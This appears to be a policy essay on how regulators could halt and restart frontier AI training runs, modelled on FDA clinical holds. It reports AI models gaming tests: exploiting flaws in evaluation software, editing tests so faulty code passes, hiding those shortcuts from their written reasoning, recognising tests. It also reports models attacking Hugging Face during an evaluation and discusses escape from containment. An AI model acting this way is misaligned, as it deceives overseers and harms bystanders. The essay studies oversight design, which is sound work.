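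*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore overstate what an ordinary user could do with the models. But they are still alarming for a developer deciding whether to continue training, because the model in its data center may have no safeguards yet.

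GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch's general index, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162. That four-point gain is less than four months of progress at the recent rate, so a regulator watching only that index might have let training continue.

Part of the jump comes from the way the test works. A model has to complete a long series of steps to take over a network, and one failure can end the attempt. If an attack has 32 steps and the model succeeds at each one 90 percent of the time, it will complete the whole attack only 3 percent of the time. If its success rate per step rises by a tenth, to 99 percent, it will complete the attack 72 percent of the time.

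Tests with many separate problems show a more gradual change. The security company Irregular gave both models 226 hacking challenges. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 percent) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38 percent). That is a steep rise, but a developer testing regularly would have had a reasonable chance of noticing it as scores rose.

The jump on Zero Energy is real in the most important sense, because attackers care about whether the whole attack works. A developer needs to test a model on the separate challenges for early warning, and on the full network to find out whether it is already dangerous. The results compare different models rather than checkpoints of one run, so they don't show how much extra training it takes to go from never succeeding to always succeeding.

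### New tools and settings

A model can also become more capable after training has stopped. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol at first did badly on a set of puzzle games. Its score tripled without any new training after OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and could compress long histories.

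Small amounts of extra training can also have large effects. Epoch lists an estimate that individual post-training techniques usually improved performance as much as a 5-fold to 30-fold increase in training compute would have. A cap on the main run's compute would hardly restrict these techniques, since they generally use much less.

Better tools or extra training can make an existing checkpoint more capable, whereas a better syringe does not make a dose of a drug stronger. Developers therefore have good reason to test each checkpoint with the best tools available and after some extra training. Otherwise a developer could pass a test in March and discover in May that the same checkpoint can do something dangerous.

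### How a fixed cap loosens

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, but how quickly is very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found gains of 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025.

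In February 2026 Epoch's Anson Ho estimated that efficiency grows about 10 times a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80 percent chance that the rate is between 2 and 50 times. At 10 times a year, efficiency doubles every 3.6 months. Ho used his judgment to draw the estimate from several studies, and he admits that it might change from day to day.

Suppose a regulator caps training at 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how much compute a developer would have needed, on the day the cap took effect, to train a model as capable as those it could later train within the cap.

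| Annual gain in training efficiency | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.8 × 10^26 | 5.7 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^26 |
| 10 times | 7.1 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^27 |
| 50 times | 1.1 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^28 |

If the developer had originally planned a run of 10^27 FLOP, it could train an equally capable model under the cap after about five months, at Ho's central estimate. To keep the cap equally strict, the regulator would have to halve it every 3.6 months, bringing it to 4 × 10^25 FLOP after a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that the regulator couldn't keep lowering the cap forever, because dangerous training would eventually fit on small computing clusters that no government monitors.

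The table applies to new runs. A developer that resumes a halted run can't redo the first 4 × 10^26 FLOP of training with more efficient methods, so better methods weaken a cap on that run more slowly than a cap on a new one. But the developer could start another run with those methods, so an order would have to cover both the resumed run and any new ones.

Caps may hold up better than the table suggests, because some of the biggest improvements work best in very large runs. Epoch describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind most current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most progress is of this kind, developers need to keep scaling up to benefit from it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version, in which capability would eventually stagnate if compute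 stopped growing. It also warns that a long cap might push researchers to find methods that make better use of small runs.

Much of the recent progress seems to come from better training data, which may depend less on scale. So a cap on scale probably slows a developer down, but nobody can say with much confidence by how much. I would not rely on one for more than a few months without revising it.

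### Small experiments during a hold

AI models may also be speeding up the search for better methods. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments in AI research. On each of eight tasks, a model or a human expert proposed experiments, and a separate AI agent coded and ran them on a single chip for up to 40 hours. The study then compared how much compute the model and the best expert needed to reach the same score.

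Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Ho's similar figure of 3.6 months is for the compute needed to train a model to a given ability, while Jaffe and Sherburn measured the compute needed for experiments along the way. A model could become twice as good at choosing experiments without making the final training run twice as efficient.

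The models' final scores, not adjusted for the compute they used, doubled only every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the submissions, and it labelled none as having a truly new component. The tasks could be scored quickly and clearly, unlike much real research.

The study still matters for a partial hold. Forty hours on one chip comes to roughly 10^20 FLOP, less than a millionth of the cap in the table, so a developer whose large run is on hold could do thousands of such experiments and come back with a better training recipe. The resumed run might produce a more capable model than originally planned, with the same compute. The FDA asked Solid to show that a manufacturing change had not altered its product, and a regulator could at least require an AI developer to disclose what it changed during the hold.

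### Limits on users and systems

AI companies already limit early access to some models, much as drug trials limit enrollment. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have released models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities before offering them to more security teams.

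Limiting how many people can use a model helps prevent misuse. If one user in 1,000 would use a model to attack someone, a release to 50 carefully chosen testers is much less likely to include an attacker than a release to a million people. The company can also check what 50 testers are doing.

But Carpenter and Ezell's objection that the risks may spread applies here too, since one tester with a capable hacking model could attack a hospital network and harm thousands. The Hugging Face incident happened during a test in which the models had no outside users.

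Limiting the systems a model can reach during training is therefore the better counterpart to an enrollment limit. After the incident, OpenAI isolated risky work from the internet and designed its networks so that a single break-in would not be enough for a model to get out. It also required stronger isolation for programs that run model-written code.

These limits protect people even if the developer has misjudged what the model can do, but only up to a point, because a model that is good enough at hacking can attack the barriers themselves. The developer has to strengthen containment before the model improves, so the security upgrade should come before the compute increase.

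### Stopping to test

The AI counterpart of Rocket's four-week gap between patients is a forced stop after each increase in compute, while testers examine the new checkpoint. The stop can be shorter than the gap in a medical trial because testers do not have to wait for a body to react. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November. A typical successful attack on Zero Energy took the model 15.4 hours and cost $168, so 30 attempts would cost about $5,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of a large training run.

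Designing the tests is harder than running them. The Zero Energy test was supposed to stay unbeaten for much longer, but the Astra models beat it the first time AISI tried them. Now that a model beats it on every run, the test can't show whether the next model is more dangerous. A developer restarting in steps needs tests that the model still mostly fails, and harder ones ready for when it starts to pass.

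Some results will also be unclear. When the testing organization METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, the result depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. The model had exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. Counting those attempts as failures could make a model look weak even though it had broken into the test software. Under a stop rule, a result like that should be a reason to wait, just as FDA can hold a first trial because information is missing.

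Unlike a blood test, testing an AI model can harm bystanders. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. The developer needs to secure the test environment before testing and keep monitoring between stops. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. The company estimates that monitoring an activity adds about 20 percent to its compute use.

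### A hypothetical run restarted in four steps

Suppose a developer plans a 100-day training run of 10^27 FLOP, at a steady 10^25 FLOP a day. After 40 days, at 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the model solves 60 of 200 hacking challenges. The developer halts the run because it had expected the model to solve 40. All the numbers in this example are invented, including the limits for stopping.

The remaining training would multiply total compute by 2.5, which would add roughly 3.3 points to the index, judging by Epoch's trends. This estimate assumes that compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 10-fold, a combined 50-fold, while the index rises 14 points. With Ho's full range for efficiency, the gain is between 2.3 and 5.6 points. That range includes the four-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, over which OpenAI's models went from losing every time on Zero Energy to winning every time. Finishing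 this run in one go could plausibly bring as big a change.

The developer therefore divides the rest of the training into four steps. Because ability tends to follow proportional increases in compute, each step multiplies the total compute by about 1.26. Before each test after the restart, the developer copies the model, gives the copy some extra training in hacking and equips it with the best available tools.

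| Total compute at the stop | Days of training since the last stop | Test | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^26 | 0 | Security staff attack the sealed training environment | Do not restart if they reach the internet |
| 5 × 10^26 | 10 | 200 hacking challenges and 30 attempts on a hardened network | Stop if the model solves more than 75 challenges or breaks into the network once |
| 6.3 × 10^26 | 13 | Same tests | Stop at more than 90 challenges or one break-in |
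| 7.9 × 10^26 | 16 | Same tests, with a harder network in reserve | Stop at more than 105 challenges or one break-in |
| 10^27 | 21 | Same tests, plus attempts by outside experts to defeat the safeguards | No wider use after more than 120 challenges, one break-in or a serious safeguard failure |

If testing takes a week each time, the four rounds before the final one add 28 days to the remaining 60 days of training.

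Now suppose the model solves 70 challenges at 5 × 10^26 and 84 at 6.3 × 10^26. Both results are within the limits, but at 6.3 × 10^26 the model also breaks into the network in two of 30 attempts. The developer halts training and returns to the checkpoint at 5 × 10^26, losing 13 days of training, or 13 percent of the planned run. Without the stops, it might have trained for another 37 days before discovering the problem, and the model would have been more capable by then.

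The developer could restart from the earlier checkpoint after removing some of the training tasks or strengthening its containment. If it changed only the tasks, it could repeat the same step and see whether the break-ins stopped. If it changed only the containment, it should expect the break-ins to return, and it would need a new rule for how skilled at hacking a model could be before the stronger environment could no longer safely contain it.

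Small steps also make the results easier to extrapolate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP but multiplies it by 1,000 at 10^25. Developers who tested such a method only in a tiny run would badly underestimate its effect at larger scales. Here, each test informs a decision about only 26 percent more compute, so a surprise is less likely, though a sudden gain could still come within a step.

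The limits of 75, 90, 105 and 120 challenges are the weakest part of the plan. MediLink could justify its dose cap because side effects had become more common at higher doses. No comparable record links the number of hacking challenges a model solves to the damage it later causes, so the developer would have to choose the limits largely by judgment. The compute limits would also go out of date. At Ho's central rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of about 1.7 during the 88 days of testing and training, and a new run could match the original plan with only 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer free to start such a run could bypass every stop in the table.

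## Who would approve an AI restart, on what evidence and by what deadline

The US government has already halted and restored access to AI models once, though it did not restrict their training. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone who was not a US national, and Anthropic switched both models off for all users. Two weeks later, Anthropic could offer Mythos 5 to a few trusted organizations again. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, on conditions that Anthropic accepted, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

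In FDA terms, the hold went from full to partial to lifted within 18 days. But FDA would have had to give the company written reasons and a list of corrections. The government had not made its order public when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it, and accounts differ on what ended the restrictions. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That term is vague, and another developer could not learn from this episode what it would have to fix.

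### A list of deficiencies and one reply

Suppose a regulator had ordered the halt in the four-step example, after the model proved better at hacking than its developer had predicted. Following FDA's procedure, the regulator would send the developer a list of deficiencies and the evidence needed to resolve each one. *Certified Safe* proposes something similar for the release of a finished model: the regulator writes the requirements line by line, and the developer plans a set of experiments to meet each of them. For a restart, the list might look like this:

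| Deficiency | What the developer submits | How reviewers check it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is better at hacking than predicted | An explanation, and new predictions for each later stop | Repeat the tests with the best available tools |
| The training environment may not contain a stronger model | Results of attacks on it by outside specialists | Choose the specialists and read the network logs |
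| The model's written reasoning may be misleading | A record of every reward and penalty used in training | Compare what the model did with what it wrote |
| Thieves could copy the checkpoint | Access records and security tests | Inspect the systems that store it |

The developer would answer every item in one submission. Staff would have five working days to check that it was complete before judging the quality of the evidence. A developer that left out its training records would learn of the omission within a week instead of a month.

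Once the submission was complete, the regulator would have a fixed period to reply in writing. It could let the run finish, let it continue up to a stated amount of compute, or keep it stopped. It would give reasons for any part that remained on hold.

When everything must go in one submission, the slowest item delays the rest. The regulator could limit the effect of that delay by exempting some work from the order at the start, such as safety tests on the halted checkpoint. But it should not let a developer resume training because three of the four items look fine, since good security against thieves, for example, doesn't stop the model itself from getting out.

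### The restart application as a safety case

A complete response to FDA deals with problems that reviewers have already found. A safety case must also cover dangers that nobody has raised yet. In it, the developer claims that a system is safe enough for a stated use, breaks that claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) comes fairly close to this format. It finds that AI is not yet significantly speeding up AI research from end to end, and it sets out the key assumptions behind its assessment of whether people could lose control of the model.

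Splitting up the argument helps reviewers find its weakest part and see how quickly small doubts add up. If a case depends on five independent claims and reviewers are 95 percent sure of each, they should be only 77 percent sure that all five are true.

A developer that wants to restart training could argue that its model is unable to cause serious harm. This argument is the easiest to test, but it suits a restart poorly because further training is meant to make the model more capable. Reviewers have to use tests of the halted checkpoint to judge a model that does not exist yet. Resuming training in short steps reduces this problem.

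The developer could instead argue that its barriers would hold even if the model attacked them. Human specialists can test this by attacking the barriers themselves, so the evidence does not depend on the model's honesty. The evidence is reliable only if the specialists are at least as good at hacking as the model will be at the next stop.

The weakest argument is that the model could do harm but would not try. Reviewers would have to infer this from the model's past behavior and from what it writes about its own decisions.

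None of these arguments can show that the list of dangers is complete. Drug reviewers cannot be certain of that either, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that the things that can go wrong with a drug are usually well known. Liver damage, for example, has been studied so much that reviewers have standard ways to measure it and estimate its likelihood. AI reviewers have no comparable record. Salvador writes in *Certified Safe* that producing a comprehensive list of requirements, and reliable experiments to test them, is among the main obstacles to approving AI models at all.

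A restart application should therefore make a narrow claim. A developer may be able to show that it can safely train a model to 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a sealed environment. It would not yet need to show that the finished model will be safe to sell.

### Evidence that comes from the model

When a patient in Intellia's trial fell ill, doctors could measure the damage with a blood test, and the result did not depend on what the patient wanted them to believe. People reviewing an AI model have some similar evidence. Network logs record whether the model reached the internet, and reviewers can observe whether it took over a test network. But to understand why the model did something, they rely partly on its written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer.

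Training can spoil that evidence by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means earning a high score without doing the task properly, for example by changing a program's tests so that faulty code passes. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

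According to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to such shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning over the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more common. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

If the 26 percent figure fairly measures the increase in shortcuts, then for every 100 the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end. The number it didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46.

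This was a small run and not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. But in a comparable Google run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is decent evidence that the penalty caused the change.

Google found this mistake in its own records. A regulator can't assume that every developer will check its own, so under the list of deficiencies above, the developer would have to submit the rewards and penalties themselves, not just a promise that none of them applied to the reasoning. Reviewers would also need several saved checkpoints, so they could count the shortcuts the model took at each one and see what share its reasoning mentioned. If later checkpoints took just as many shortcuts but mentioned fewer of them, that would be a reason to keep the run stopped.

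The right test may not exist when reviewers need it. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because researchers had not yet built the benchmark that measures it. A regulator would therefore need the right to retest a model after letting its training restart.

A model may also behave well because it recognizes a test. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it. If a model passed 300 such tests without a failure, reviewers could be 95 percent confident that it would fail less than about 1 percent of the time. If it had recognized half of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only 150 would count, and the limit would double to about 2 percent. If it had recognized all of them, reviewers would have learned nothing about how it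 behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

### Who tests the model and who signs the decision

The bills in Congress differ on who should do the testing. The SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on independent organizations (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Khan makes a good case for at least considering government testers. There are only about five frontier developers, so the number of reviews should be manageable, and a government evaluator does not depend on fees from the company it examines. It would probably still have to hire former employees of these companies, and some would want to go back.

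Anthropic (2026) proposed a way to make outside evaluators more independent. The government would rate them on the rigor of their public reasoning, and in high-stakes cases it could randomly assign highly rated ones to developers. Evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report and have access to its most capable models. Anthropic proposed this for routine risk assessments, but it suits restarts even better, because a developer with an expensive run on hold has a strong reason to look for a lenient evaluator.

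At FDA, a division director would decide whether to allow a restart, but the commerce secretary settled Anthropic's case in June. A cabinet secretary is more accountable to the public for a risk that could kill many people. But a secretary also has other business with AI companies and could make a restart depend on something unrelated to safety. A phrase as vague as "alignment" with US interests would easily allow that.

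One of Anthropic's options would limit this discretion by letting the agency act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an assessment that found a significant risk of catastrophe, and never on its own view of the risk. This would protect developers from political pressure, but it would also prevent the agency from keeping a run stopped because of classified intelligence that the evaluators had not seen. A more workable arrangement would let a senior career official decide from the written list, and let the secretary overrule that official only by giving written reasons.

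### How long a review should take

Thirty days seems very long for a review in AI. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that Google released four models in seven weeks in the fall of 2026. At that rate, about two rival models would come out during a single review.

Release dates overstate how far a pause would set a developer back, though, because companies often release several versions of similar technology. At the recent rate of progress on Epoch's general index, a developer that paused for 30 days would fall behind by a little over one point. OpenAI started its largest run at least four weeks after the July incident, with no regulator involved, and the government's voluntary testing program also allows up to 30 days.

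More seriously, 30 days may be too short for the reviewers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models, had only about 30 staff in 2026. Suppose a review takes six specialists three weeks and the office has ten people who can do that work, so it can handle only one review at a time. If two developers apply on the same day, one gets an answer after 21 days and the other after 42, which is past the 30-day limit. With two more specialists, the office could finish both reviews in 21 days.

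Funding would help, though not immediately. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year, and argues that running tests is relatively cheap. It is harder to compete with AI companies for experts and to build secure computers for classified work. The White House has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, so government and industry will be recruiting from the same small group of experts.

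More staff can't speed up every review. If reviewers discovered on day ten that they needed a new test like Zero Energy, which took five months to build, no reasonable deadline would be long enough. The regulator should choose its tests when it orders the halt and prepare them while the developer works on its response. Thirty days would then be a sensible limit for the first restart. The limit for later steps could be 14 days, since the reviewers would already know the model and have the tests ready.

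Congress has had to lengthen a deadline like this before. According to *Certified Safe*, a 1938 law gave FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe new drug, and Congress extended the limit to 180 days after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects.

### If the deadline passes without an answer

If the regulator misses its deadline, the run could stay stopped, as a held trial does under FDA's rule. The run could also resume automatically, or the developer could be limited to what the regulator had already permitted.

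To compare these rules, suppose a regulator receives 120 restart applications and answers ten of them 20 days after the deadline. That is about the same share of late answers as FDA had in fiscal 2024. The reviewers would eventually approve seven of the ten and refuse three.

| Rule for a missed deadline | Runs that resume but should not have | Sound applications delayed by 20 days |
|---|---|---|
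| Stay stopped | 0 | 7 |
| Resume automatically | 3 | 0 |
| Resume within existing limits | 0, if the limits are safe | 7, though some work can continue |

Staying stopped delays developers by an average of a little over one day across all 120 applications. Under automatic resumption, three runs would train for 20 days before the refusal arrived. In the four-step example, that would take the model from 4 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, well past the first planned stop. The true number of bad restarts could be higher than three, because reviewers are most likely to be late with the hardest cases.

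Automatic resumption also gives developers a reason to overload the office, for instance by filing 10,000 pages one week before a rival's deadline. Khan criticizes OpenAI's plan to let developers release a model when a review runs late, because the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead.

Letting work continue within existing limits is a good rule for drugs. Larimar's patients could keep taking 25 milligrams while FDA considered 50. But a developer that has trained a model to its approved limit cannot continue the run, because any further training adds to the total. Under this rule, the developer could do only safety tests and small experiments.

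It is probably best to keep the run stopped until the regulator decides, and to put pressure on the regulator to do so. The regulator could extend its deadline once, by 14 days, with a written explanation. After that, the developer could ask a court to order a decision, but not a restart. This would give the company a remedy for delay without letting a run resume merely because the regulator missed a deadline.

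### Why a developer would cooperate

A drug sponsor rarely fights a clinical hold, because it will need FDA's approval later to sell the drug. Carpenter and Ezell add that even a company with profitable drugs on the market has reason to behave well, because the newest products earn the most and the same regulator will judge them too. A good reputation can make approval more likely and faster.

AI developers also depend on their newest models, and a model loses its lead much faster than a drug loses its patent, so the threat of a delayed release should strongly influence them. When the government froze Fable 5, paying customers had to use other models, and Anthropic spent much of June in Washington arguing its case, The Next Web reported. But that freeze was an emergency measure, and US developers do not normally need permission to release a model.

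Congress could require a license to release a model, as the MONITOR Act would. One variation in Anthropic's framework would bar a company that had broken the rules from releasing further advanced models until it corrected the violations. A developer that resumed a halted run without permission would then risk the release of all its future advanced models, not just the one it was training.

Customers can have a similar effect. Carpenter and Ezell describe health insurers as regulators in practice, because a drug they don't cover is hard to sell. OpenAI's June plan would bar federal agencies from using frontier models that had not gone through a recognized safety evaluation. The government could easily extend that ban to any model whose developer had ignored a halt. The ban would matter most to companies with large public contracts and might hardly affect one that sold mainly to consumers.

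All of these incentives depend on sales, which weakens them for AI. Unlike a drug company with an unsold drug, a developer can benefit from an unreleased model by using it to write code and design the next model. *Certified Safe* lists unauthorized internal use among the problems an approval system would face. Permission to restart should therefore cover internal use as well as training, and fines for violations should be large enough to outweigh what the company could gain by using the model itself.

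The regulator would also have to detect violations. Drug trials involve hospitals, doctors and ethics boards outside the company, and Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA sees trial results on roughly the same schedule as the sponsor. Almost everyone involved in an AI training run works for the developer. Inspectors inside the company would help, as would legal protection for employees who report that a run has quietly resumed.

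### Training abroad and rivals that continue

PepGen kept treating patients in other countries while its US sites were on hold. Moving an AI run abroad would be quicker than moving a trial in one respect, because a developer can copy the model over a network. A full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model might take up 16 terabytes, which would take less than four hours to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

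It would still need somewhere to train. If 60 days of work remained and the only cluster available abroad was a fifth as large, finishing would take 300 days. Controls on chip exports help limit the computing power available abroad, though less so as other countries build more data centers.

Unlike a clinical hold, an AI order should apply to the developer and the checkpoint wherever the computers are, so that a US company could not avoid it by renting chips overseas. The government used export controls in June to block foreign nationals' access to two models, and it could presumably try to use the same controls to stop a company from sending a checkpoint abroad.

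A US order cannot bind an independent foreign developer. The US could keep that developer's models out of the American market, much as the FDA can refuse to accept an unacceptable foreign trial as evidence for approving a drug, but that would not deter a military project with no customers.

A rival that keeps training is a harder problem. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its nearest competitor and stays on hold for four months. The competitor would then be a month ahead, perhaps with the same dangerous abilities and none of the new safeguards. This may be acceptable if the fault was specific to the halted run, such as a badly secured test network. But if any model would become dangerous at that level of ability, stopping only the leader mostly changes which developer reaches it first.

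The regulator could reduce this problem by giving rivals the same tests and halting any run with similar results and equally weak containment. The developer that reported its problem honestly would then not be the only one halted. Anthropic proposes a general rule of this kind, in which an agency would hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standards.

If countries took the same approach, their governments would have to trust each other's tests. OpenAI argues that a lack of shared measurements could intensify competition. It suggests that the network of AI safety institutes could develop common methods for checking whether countries are following agreed safeguards. Britain's institute has already tested several models from American companies.

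Countries would find it easier to share the evidence than to share the decision. If ten countries each had a veto over restarts, and each had a 10 percent chance of objecting for reasons of its own, at least one would object 65 percent of the time, and governments would soon stop asking for approval. A majority vote would avoid that, but a country that hosted a valuable run might ignore the vote.

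A more realistic system would leave the decision with the country where the developer is based and give an international team access to the tests. The team would report within the same 30 days, and the national regulator could not allow a restart until it had answered the team's objections in writing. Some results would have to stay secret, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network would show others how to do it. The team could still report which deficiencies remained, so that other governments would know whether to halt similar runs.
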